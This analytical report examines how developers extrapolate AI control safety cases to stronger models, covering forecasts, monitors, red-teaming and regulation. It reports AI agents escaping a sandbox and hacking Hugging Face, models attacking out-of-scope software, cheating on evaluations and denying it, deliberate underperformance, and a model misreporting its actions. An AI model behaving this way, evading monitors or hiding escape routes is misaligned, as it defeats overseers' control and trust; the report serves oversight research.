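The slopes differ so much between games that a developer can't use one of them for its own safeguards. In Backdoor Code, the game most similar to a control evaluation, Engels and colleagues found that stronger adversaries won more often because more of their hidden code worked. Their working code was no more likely than a weaker model's to get past the overseer. The overall trend hides this difference, so a developer should fit separate trends to the model's skill at carrying out an attack and its skill at avoiding detection, since the probability of success before shutdown depends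 on both.

These are still simple games. The adversaries were following instructions to deceive, people could often spot the hidden code easily, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out.

### Forecasts and outcomes

After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, forecast that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models operating beyond human control. The forecast held when METR later tested one such successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and measured a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was on trend. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time.

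The forecast covered a small step, and METR also checked that nothing important had changed in the model's architecture, training incentives or what it had access to. But the interval around the measurement ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so a model well off the trend could have passed the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less success predicting progress on hacking tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

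Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A developer that had set its margin using the earlier estimate of 8 months would have allowed for less than half the growth that the later estimate implied, and actual growth was faster than both estimates.

AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That seems stable, but leaving out a model from the middle of a series only tests how well the trend fills a gap. A safety case requires forecasts for models newer than any in the series.

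AISI also underestimated models on its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building this simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often forecasts fail, because surprises attract more attention than forecasts that come true. The cases also concern what models can do with their own safeguards off, not how often attacks defeat a developer's protections. But all the errors understated the danger, and the forecasters had better data than most developers will have on attack success.

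### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, show how much the change from one model to the next depends on the test. In one AISI simulation, models working on a security test could attack software outside the permitted scope, though nobody had asked them to. The older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while Sol did in 6.3 percent of runs and Astra in 29.2 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

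Astra's rate of 29.2% is 4.6 times Sol's rate of 6.3%, and its odds are 6.1 times Sol's. The security company Irregular tested both models on hacking challenges, and the results in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* give very different factors.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Factor by which odds rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, unrequested attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | 6.1 |
| Irregular, easy challenges | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
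| Irregular, medium challenges | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |

The 6.1 happens to be almost the same as the factor of six used for illustration earlier, but it doesn't justify that choice. It comes from a single pair of models. It also combines two quantities:

P(completed attack) = P(model attempts it) × P(success if it attempts)

If both models attempted the attack in 40 percent of runs, the success rate per attempt rose from about 16 to 73 percent. If both instead succeeded in 73 percent of attempts, the share of runs with an attempt rose from about 9 to 40 percent. A control evaluation makes the model attack in every run, so it would show a large increase in the first case and none in the second. We can't tell from the two overall rates which case is closer to the truth.

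The results also don't show how many attacks would have got past the classifiers OpenAI designed to block this behaviour, because AISI had switched them off. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Willingness to misbehave doesn't consistently rise or fall as models get stronger. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Results that point the other way could also be right, since the tests put the models in different situations. A developer that had only one set of results would predict either a much safer successor or a much more dangerous one.

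A fall in visible misbehaviour can also be misleading. In its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to evade detection. Control evaluations avoid this problem by assuming hostile intent, so a developer making a control-based safety case needs the trend in how often attempts at misbehaviour succeed.

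### When the capability axis fails

To use any of these trends, the developer has to know where the stronger model lies on the capability axis. METR could not establish this for Sol. The model often cheated on METR's software tasks by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. Its capability estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

METR normally counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

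Even Sol's rank among existing models is unclear. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or roughly a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Suppose a developer had found that the odds of a successful attack doubled whenever the time horizon doubled. If the attack success rate on this trend were 1 percent at 11.3 hours, it would be about 19 percent at 270 hours. The developer could not determine which of the two rates to expect from the trend alone, even if it knew the trend exactly.

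The right way to count cheating attempts depends partly on what the estimate is for. A model that finds a loophole hasn't shown that it can do 270 hours of honest work, so the highest figure probably overstates its skill at software. But skill at finding loopholes would help a model attack its safeguards, and counting every cheating attempt as a failure leaves that skill out.

METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that is hard to measure. But if evaluators use the trend to estimate a model's capabilities, they can't then use that model to test whether the trend holds.

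Models other than Sol also cheat. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating in its hacking evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Tests also run out of tasks that are hard enough for stronger models. The longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. But recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the limit understates their abilities the most and makes the trend look flatter than it is.

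### Attacks that no weaker model could try

Some changes that look sudden result from gradual ones. Suppose an attack succeeds only if a model completes five steps, and the model has the same chance of completing each one.

| Success at each step | Success at all five | Expected successes in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 9 |
| 70% | 17% | 50 |
| 90% | 59% | 177 |

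A developer testing the weakest of these models would have about a 48 percent chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials. The attack would then seem to appear suddenly a generation or two later, even though models' skill at each step had been rising steadily. The developer can anticipate this by recording how far each attempt gets. AISI does something similar in one of its simulated networks by counting how many of 32 steps a model completes.

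This only works if the evaluators know the steps. Earlier AISI networks contained a route that the designers had planted, but Zero Energy did not. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports a sharp difference between generations, with Sol never succeeding and GPT-6 Astra succeeding in all 11 runs it completed. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on any of its earlier networks.

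If Sol made 12 attempts (the reports don't give the number), a margin of six times its odds of success would have been too small to cover its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Twelve failures give an upper bound of 22 percent on Sol's success rate, and multiplying the odds by six raises this to 63 percent. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts, which gives a lower bound of 76 percent. Even from Sol's upper bound to Astra's lower bound, the comparison most favourable to the margin, the odds rose by a factor of 11.

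Zero Energy was not a control evaluation. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The jump in success therefore reflects greater capability, and good monitoring might have caught many of the additional successes.

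Engels and colleagues' three-part curve shows why weaker models may give no warning of such a jump. If every proxy is below the level at which a strategy starts to work, the results form a flat line at zero. Adding more proxies from the same range makes the line more precise without revealing where it will bend. In symbols, if a is the chance that the known attacks succeed and b is the chance that a new one does, and the two are independent, then

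P(success) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Because b is zero for every weaker model, the developer can fit a trend only to a. If that trend correctly forecasts a at 11.5 percent, but the successor also has a new attack that works 30 percent of the time, its actual success rate is 38 percent, which is above the 25 percent upper end of the prediction interval calculated earlier.

A developer can test for a new strategy if its red team can imagine it. If the proxy can't manage one of the steps, the red team can complete that step for it and measure how often the proxy completes the rest. AISI found records of earlier incidents valuable in deciding what to look for in Astra. It has no established method for finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and it describes finding them as an "urgent and open technical question".

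## How did developers and regulators handle the step to stronger models?

Developers have had no trend they could trust when deciding whether to train and release stronger models. Anthropic at first tried to keep each step small and leave room for error. OpenAI faced this decision after a serious incident in 2026 and relied mostly on stricter safeguards and on tests with the strongest models it had.

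### Compute buffers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its public plan for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. Under the early versions, from 2023 and 2024, evaluators looked for warning signs at a lower level of ability than the one Anthropic considered dangerous, so a model that showed none could still improve somewhat without becoming dangerous. Anthropic measured this improvement in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. It planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase.

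Suppose a model becomes dangerous at compute level D, and the tests pick up warning signs from D/b onwards, so that b is the buffer. If the developer tests each time compute grows by a factor of k, a model that has just passed can grow by at most k before the next test. The buffer is wide enough if

b ≥ k

If developers test at every fourfold increase in compute, the warning signs have to be visible by the time the model has a quarter of the dangerous amount.

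OpenAI's first framework had shorter steps. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled, using model versions it had fine-tuned for dangerous abilities. Shorter steps allow a smaller buffer but require more frequent tests. A sixteenfold increase in effective compute takes four rounds of tests if the developer tests at every doubling, instead of two if it tests at every fourfold increase.

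*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that Anthropic's steps between tests, each a fourfold increase in compute, might have been too long. In-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Another ability that changes the risk might therefore emerge over a threefold increase or less. The example doesn't prove that the steps were too long, since tests at every fourfold increase would have caught in-context learning partway. But the buffer depended on dangerous abilities emerging more slowly, which nobody had shown.

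Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from 2026, has no compute checkpoints, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic now plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. When it releases a new model, it analyses what has changed since the last report. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do this analysis after realising that it is needed. The policy also replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong case for safety. Anthropic now assumes that models are capable of autonomy instead of testing for it.

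A written argument can cover changes that compute doesn't capture, such as better tools. But Anthropic no longer has a number that determines in advance when it has to test. Thezvi objects that Anthropic both makes the argument and judges whether it is good enough, and that the policy has no gate before release. The 30 days are also a weakness if the threat is the model itself, because a hostile model could do damage inside the company before the analysis is ready.

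### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a test of hacking ability. In response, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then cleared the workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. At the time, it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the Critical threshold for hacking.

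Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company later tested the safeguards from its public products against the incident and believes they would have prevented it. If so, the main problem was where the safeguards applied, not how good they were. OpenAI could have gotten an excellent result from a control evaluation of its public products and still had no warning about its research clusters.

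Slowing down was expensive for OpenAI. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI also reported great cost and delays from rebuilding its research environments. It still kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause ended, while it checked its safeguards at a smaller scale.

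OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The company said it did so because new safety and security requirements were in place. From this we know that the safeguards existed, but not how well they would work against the model that the run was going to produce.

Four days later, OpenAI published results that were mostly about Astra, which it called its most aligned model to date. In tests designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. In another experiment, an automatic reviewer blocked one of Astra's actions, and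 Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

The improvement in these tests is large, but AISI's simulation of unrequested attacks suggested a decline. Even if 100 independent tests produced no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three.

But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and *Path to Astra* doesn't show how the results for the current version apply to a stronger one. The tests with Sol and Astra measured what the models did, not whether the safeguards would have stopped a determined attack. A control argument for the restart would have needed an attack success rate from the smaller runs, an estimate of how much more capable the large run could make the model, and a point at which OpenAI would stop. *Path to Astra* has none of these. OpenAI may have had them internally, but outsiders can't check them.

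OpenAI tied some safeguards to capability. For any model at Sol's level or above, it requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

A rule like this is easy to apply to a finished model, but a model in training can reach the next level before anyone tests it. The developer could avoid this by training the model from the start under the safeguards for the highest level it might reach. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so this precaution would be costly but not prohibitive.

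In September, a model in training got limited access to the internet through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI had red-teamed its research environments during the summer pause. It had also designed its new network controls so that a single compromise would not be enough to reach the internet. The September gap shows why "the requirements are in place" is poor evidence that a model can't get out. It doesn't prove that the red-teaming or the design was careless, because OpenAI was still introducing the controls and the gap may have opened later.

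### Safety cases for training

OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases about a week after that incident. The Indian Express points out that they cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people start using the model. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks the run. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also include worst-case stress tests, a chance for staff to argue in advance that the run will go wrong, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve.

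By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, as Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run. It can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if Control Room fails, no job can continue.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warns of new complexity at each level of capability. That warning also applies to its plan from August. If a larger run can produce behaviour that smaller ones don't, smaller-scale training can reveal problems with the safeguards but can't establish that they will hold.

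Thezvi thinks OpenAI's list is good, but that completing it would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts arguments that enumerate risks, which is reasonable because a stronger model may pose one that isn't on the list. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when the safeguards stop it, which would give the developer data on how often its safeguards work.

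### Red-teaming with checkpoints

When a developer tests its containment by having checkpoints from the target model's training run attack it, the developer has less to extrapolate than with an older model, because the checkpoints share the target's architecture and much of its training. The developer can also repeat the test as training continues.

Suppose a run will multiply the model's odds of beating the safeguards by six, and the developer divides it into four stretches with a test before each. If progress is steady, each stretch multiplies the odds by the fourth root of six, or about 1.57. If one test puts an upper bound of 2.6 percent on the success rate, the rate would be at most about 4 percent at the end of the next stretch. Extrapolating over the whole run would give 13.8 percent. The highest acceptable rate in the earlier example with a 10 percent risk limit was 5.6 percent, so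 the developer could approve the next stretch but not the whole run.

This also means the developer should pause if any test gives a bound above about 3.6 percent, because the next stretch could then take the rate past 5.6 percent.

Tests on training checkpoints work much like the compute buffers in Anthropic's early policy, and they have the same weakness. If the model suddenly learns a new kind of attack between tests, the developer finds out only at the next one. Checkpoint tests also can't justify starting a training run, because no checkpoints exist yet.

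Before a run starts, a developer's existing models are the best attackers available. OpenAI's strongest models try to escape and test whether they can communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Every gap they find is real, and closing it also strengthens containment against later models.

Models' failures to break in are harder to learn from. A developer that had used Sol to check the network in AISI's hardest hacking test would have thought the network secure just before training GPT-6 Astra, which got in on every run it completed. Developers also depend on their models to report the gaps they find, and a misaligned model aiming to escape would have a reason to hide the best route.

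### Replaying incidents

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

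This is one of the few cases where we can estimate a safety margin from published figures. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Control Room then needs up to 35 seconds to carry out the pause. Under this procedure, OpenAI would have stopped the agents about an hour after they escaped, more than 29 hours before the breach. Agents taking the same actions up to about 30 times as fast would still have been stopped before the breach, if they set off the alert as soon after escaping.

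A stronger model probably wouldn't do exactly the same things, though. The recorded agents could not react to the new monitors, but a model that knew about them would try to avoid setting them off. OpenAI also built the monitors after studying the incident, so the replay is like testing a trend on the data used to fit it.

The replay also counts as only one trial, because all the agents in it were part of the same campaign. With one catch in one trial, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the catch rate is only 5 percent.

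In October, OpenAI described testing its monitors on simulated incidents as well, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. These tests are closer to a control evaluation because the attacker can respond to the defence. They are again limited by the skill of the agents that play the attacker.

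The September incident was a better test of the monitors than the replay, since OpenAI could not have designed them around something that hadn't happened yet. The monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring therefore worked as a second layer of defence after containment failed. However, alerts reveal only the incidents that monitoring catches. To find out how many it misses, the developer has to search its stored records by some other method.

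### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about the model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model's access expands.

The reviews reduce the need for extrapolation because the developer has results from the model itself by the time it reaches internal use. They help least at the start of training, when all the evidence comes from other models. Reviewers can assess only the evidence they have, so they will pass a model that hides an ability throughout the research stage.

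Outsiders now check some of this evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. As thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors get access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine four claims:

- training did not reward the model for undermining its safeguards;
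- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not tried it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim matters most for control, because the others are about whether the model would attack at all. It is also the most likely to stop being true as models improve, since a stronger model may be able to plan an attack without writing down its reasoning. Apollo's assessment will run for four months, so OpenAI may well have newer models by the time it ends. Thezvi also points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to let in evaluators with the same access as employees, but the assessors have less.

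### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI cancelled the newer model's release. Developers that reuse safety evidence from an older model may assume that its successor will behave at least as well, and this result contradicts that assumption. OpenAI's earlier tests of Sol and Astra had seemed to support it.

Thezvi quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in three ways. It was less honest with users about the actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The model was not one of those whose training OpenAI had paused after the September incident.

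Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It therefore doesn't clearly show how much safety risk OpenAI would accept in an otherwise attractive model. But OpenAI found the problem by testing the model it was about to release, and extrapolation from GPT-6 Astra would probably have missed it.

This makes it harder to argue that a new version is no worse than the old one. In the self-driving example, an assessor who was only 80 percent confident that the new version was no worse had to test it for more miles than the old one. After one large improvement and one regression, a developer could hardly claim even 80 percent confidence.

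The regression would weaken a control-based safety case less, because such a case already assumes that the model is hostile. But a model that misreports its actions could lower the catch rate if human reviewers rely on its account of its work. A monitor that reads the actions directly would be less affected. The developer should therefore remeasure the catch rate for each model, even if the safeguards and the model's general ability have barely changed.

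OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models by doing more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If that works, one base model will have produced both a version OpenAI considered unfit for release and versions it considers acceptable. In that case, evidence about how one model behaves may not apply even to another model built from the same base, although evidence about what it knows might.

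### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union makes developers allow for error in their risk estimates. Its rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

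Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes the assessment a developer makes just before releasing a model. The developer compares each major risk with tiers it defined in advance and works out how far its safeguards reduce the risk. It then quantifies a safety margin and weighs the result against its criteria for acceptable risk. The margin has to account for earlier gaps or limitations in the evaluations and for the possibility that someone or something gets around the safeguards.

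A single factor for both would leave little margin. If a developer multiplied the odds of a successful attack by six, and its red team had missed as much as the one in the invented record of re-tests (a factor of 4.4), only a factor of about 1.4 would remain for everything else.

Gilbert + Tobin describe a margin for the model about to go on the market. If a developer had tested a weaker proxy instead, the difference between the two models would be a limitation of the evaluation, and the margin should cover it.

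Developers must also look at progress elsewhere in AI, including research on how capability grows with scale, new model architectures, and forecasts of better algorithms. They therefore can't treat a model's risk as fixed on the day of the test. But this research is usually about general ability, and a developer would still have to work out what it implies for attacks on its own safeguards.

The Code lets developers reuse some evidence. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Code exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Whether a model qualifies depends partly on whether it performs comparably on benchmarks, so developers can't use the exemption for a much stronger successor, which would score higher. This restriction is right for a control argument, because the reused evidence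 would come from tests with a weaker attacker.

However, "comparable" can include slightly stronger models, which "equal or weaker" would exclude, and small differences can add up. Suppose each new model has 20 percent higher odds of beating the safeguards than the last, and each counts as comparable to its predecessor. After ten such steps, the odds would be 6.2 times as high, even though no single step looked important.

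Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in safety. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of ability, but it behaved worse. A developer that wants to reuse evidence should check how the new model behaves and how easily monitors catch its misbehaviour, as well as its benchmark scores. It should also compare the new model with the last one that had a full evaluation, not just the most recent one.

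## At what capability level should developers stop relying on a control-based safety case?

Nobody has identified a capability level at which control-based safety cases stop working, and there may be no single level. In 2025 there was no consensus on where to set thresholds for loss of control. OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds in November 2026 but did not say where to set the first one. A developer can still decide in advance what would make it stop relying on a control-based safety case.

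A developer could pick a fixed capability level, such as a score on some test, and refuse to rely on control for any model above it. Or it could stop when the evidence for the safety case fails, at whatever level that happens. A fixed level is easier for outsiders to check, and it can apply before anyone has attacked the safeguards. But someone has to guess the right level, which isn't necessary with a rule based on evidence.

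A developer that stops relying on control should still keep its safeguards in place, because monitoring and access restrictions reduce the risk even when nobody can say by how much. But they can't be the main reason for judging the deployment acceptably safe.

### Four ways the evidence can fail

The developer in the running example saw 3 successful attacks in 300 trials, which gives an upper bound of 2.6 percent on the proxy's attack success rate. Monitoring catches half of all attacks in time, and the developer accepts a 10 percent chance of the harm over the whole deployment. The developer can therefore tolerate an attack success rate of up to 5.6 percent in the successor.

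The evidence fails if the successor is a better attacker than the best red team the developer can assemble. The developer can't detect this from the figure of 3 in 300, which leaves out every attack the red team never thought of, but might detect it by comparing the two directly. Suppose the developer plants 20 flaws in a copy of the safeguards. The red team finds 12 of them, and the successor finds the same 12 and seven more. If the two were equally good, there would be less than a 1 percent chance that all seven flaws found by only one of them were found by the successor, so this result would be strong evidence that the red team is weaker.

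Developers can make the comparison only once the successor exists. Before that, a strict version of the rule would forbid nearly every use of a proxy, since developers train successors to be more capable. Whether a proxy is adequate depends on whether the red team's human experts can make up for the gap in capability. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at AISI, argues in *AI Control Safety Cases* (2025) that control safety cases may not scale to superintelligence, because human red teams will eventually miss attacks that the model could find, and an AI strong enough to help them might withhold its best attacks.

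A model probably won't reach this ceiling for every kind of attack at once. As a listener pointed out after Korbak's talk, AI abilities are very uneven, so a model could out-think every human at one kind of attack while people still find attacks of other kinds that it misses. A safety case has to go by the first kind of attack for which the model reaches the ceiling, because one missed attack may be enough to cause the harm.

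Poor monitorability is another reason to stop. If p is the attack success rate, c the catch rate and R the highest acceptable risk, then the formula for deployment risk, p/(p + c), gives a minimum for the catch rate:

c ≥ p(1 − R)/R

With a 10 percent risk limit, the catch rate has to be at least nine times the attack success rate.

| Attack success rate | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
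| 2.6% | 23% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% |
| Above 10% | No catch rate is high enough |

The developer's 50 percent floor is well above the 23 percent it needs for the proxy, but it may be too low for the next model. Above 10 percent, the model's first attempt already carries more risk than the developer accepts, and monitoring can't help with an attack that has succeeded.

The catch rate also depends on whether staff stop the attacks that the monitor detects. If they stop only 80 percent of these, the monitor has to detect 29 percent of all attacks for the catch rate to reach 23 percent. A floor for monitorability alone should therefore be higher than the catch rate in the table.

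The developer also loses its evidence if it can no longer check whether the red team brought out the proxy's full ability. The proxy failed in 297 of the 300 trials. If it failed on purpose in eight of those, the real number of successes would be 11 in 300 and the upper bound would be 6 percent, which is too high. Nobody could be confident of finding eight deliberate failures among 297 by reading transcripts.

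The developer can use a password-locked copy of the proxy to measure how much hidden ability the red team recovers, then divide the bound by that fraction. A recovery rate of 90 percent raises the bound to 2.9 percent, and a rate of 40 percent raises it to 6.5 percent. On this rough calculation, the developer needs a recovery rate of at least 47 percent and should require a higher one to be safe.

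The safety margin can also grow too large. The successor's odds of success can be up to 2.2 times the proxy's before the risk exceeds 10 percent. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.9 per generation, as in the invented trend used earlier, the attack success rate reaches 4.8 percent after one generation and the deployment risk is 8.8 percent. After two generations the risk is 15 percent, so the developer could extrapolate over one generation but not two. With a factor of six, it couldn't extrapolate at all.

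### Where the rules disagree

Suppose the developer requires a catch rate of at least 40 percent and a recovery rate of at least 75 percent. The table shows four things it might learn as it prepares for the successor. In each case, only one of the four rules would make it stop. The numbers are invented.

| Finding | Attack success rate | Catch rate | Deployment risk | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
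| The successor finds flaws that the red team missed | 4.8% | 50% | 8.8% | Weaker red team |
| Monitoring catches fewer attacks | 2.6% | 30% | 8.0% | Low monitorability |
| The red team recovers half of a locked copy's hidden ability | 5.2% | 50% | 9.4% | Unreliable elicitation |
| The successor is much better at known attacks | 6.5% | 50% | 11.5% | Risk above the limit |

The developer should stop relying on the control-based safety case when the red team is weaker than the successor. The estimated risk is only 8.8 percent, but that estimate came from the red team. The 9.4 percent estimate doesn't justify continuing either, because it assumes that the locked copy shows how much the red team missed in the proxy. A team that misses half of a known ability may miss far more of an unknown one.

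Low monitorability is a less clear case. The 8.0 percent already accounts for the lower catch rate, so a floor of 40 percent would block a deployment that meets the risk limit. The developer might still want to keep the floor as an early warning, because if the catch rate fell by the same proportion again, to 18 percent, the risk would rise to 12.6 percent even if the model became no better at attacking.

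This suggests using the risk limit as the main rule and the other three to decide whether to trust the estimate at all. A developer that checked only the risk limit would approve the first three cases in the table.

The choice of rule makes no difference for a catastrophe. Even if monitoring caught every attack that did not succeed at once, the deployment risk would be at least p. The bound of 2.6 percent is 26 times the example limit of 0.1 percent, so the developer should not rely on control even for the proxy.

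### Perplexity as a fixed level

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Specifying that level requires a scale that all developers can use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The developer shows the model a passage that was not in its training data and records the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

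log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.8 is equivalent to 2.2 tokens.

OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki links several scores to what the models could do.

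| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Further new abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and that OpenAI may not be testing for it. So a developer can use a perplexity score as a warning that a new kind of attack may be coming, but not to predict the score at which a model will start to defeat the developer's safeguards.

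The warning could be fairly urgent. A limit set to come before these unknown abilities would have to be above 0.7, so a model at 0.76 would be less than 0.06 away from it. That is smaller than the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki on four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also ignores what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, step-by-step reasoning doesn't improve the score, "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities". Finally, nobody knows the lowest score any model could reach.

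The last weakness makes it hard to say how far apart successive limits should be. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a third of a model's avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.5, but two thirds if it is 0.65. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow much larger steps in ability near the bottom of the scale.

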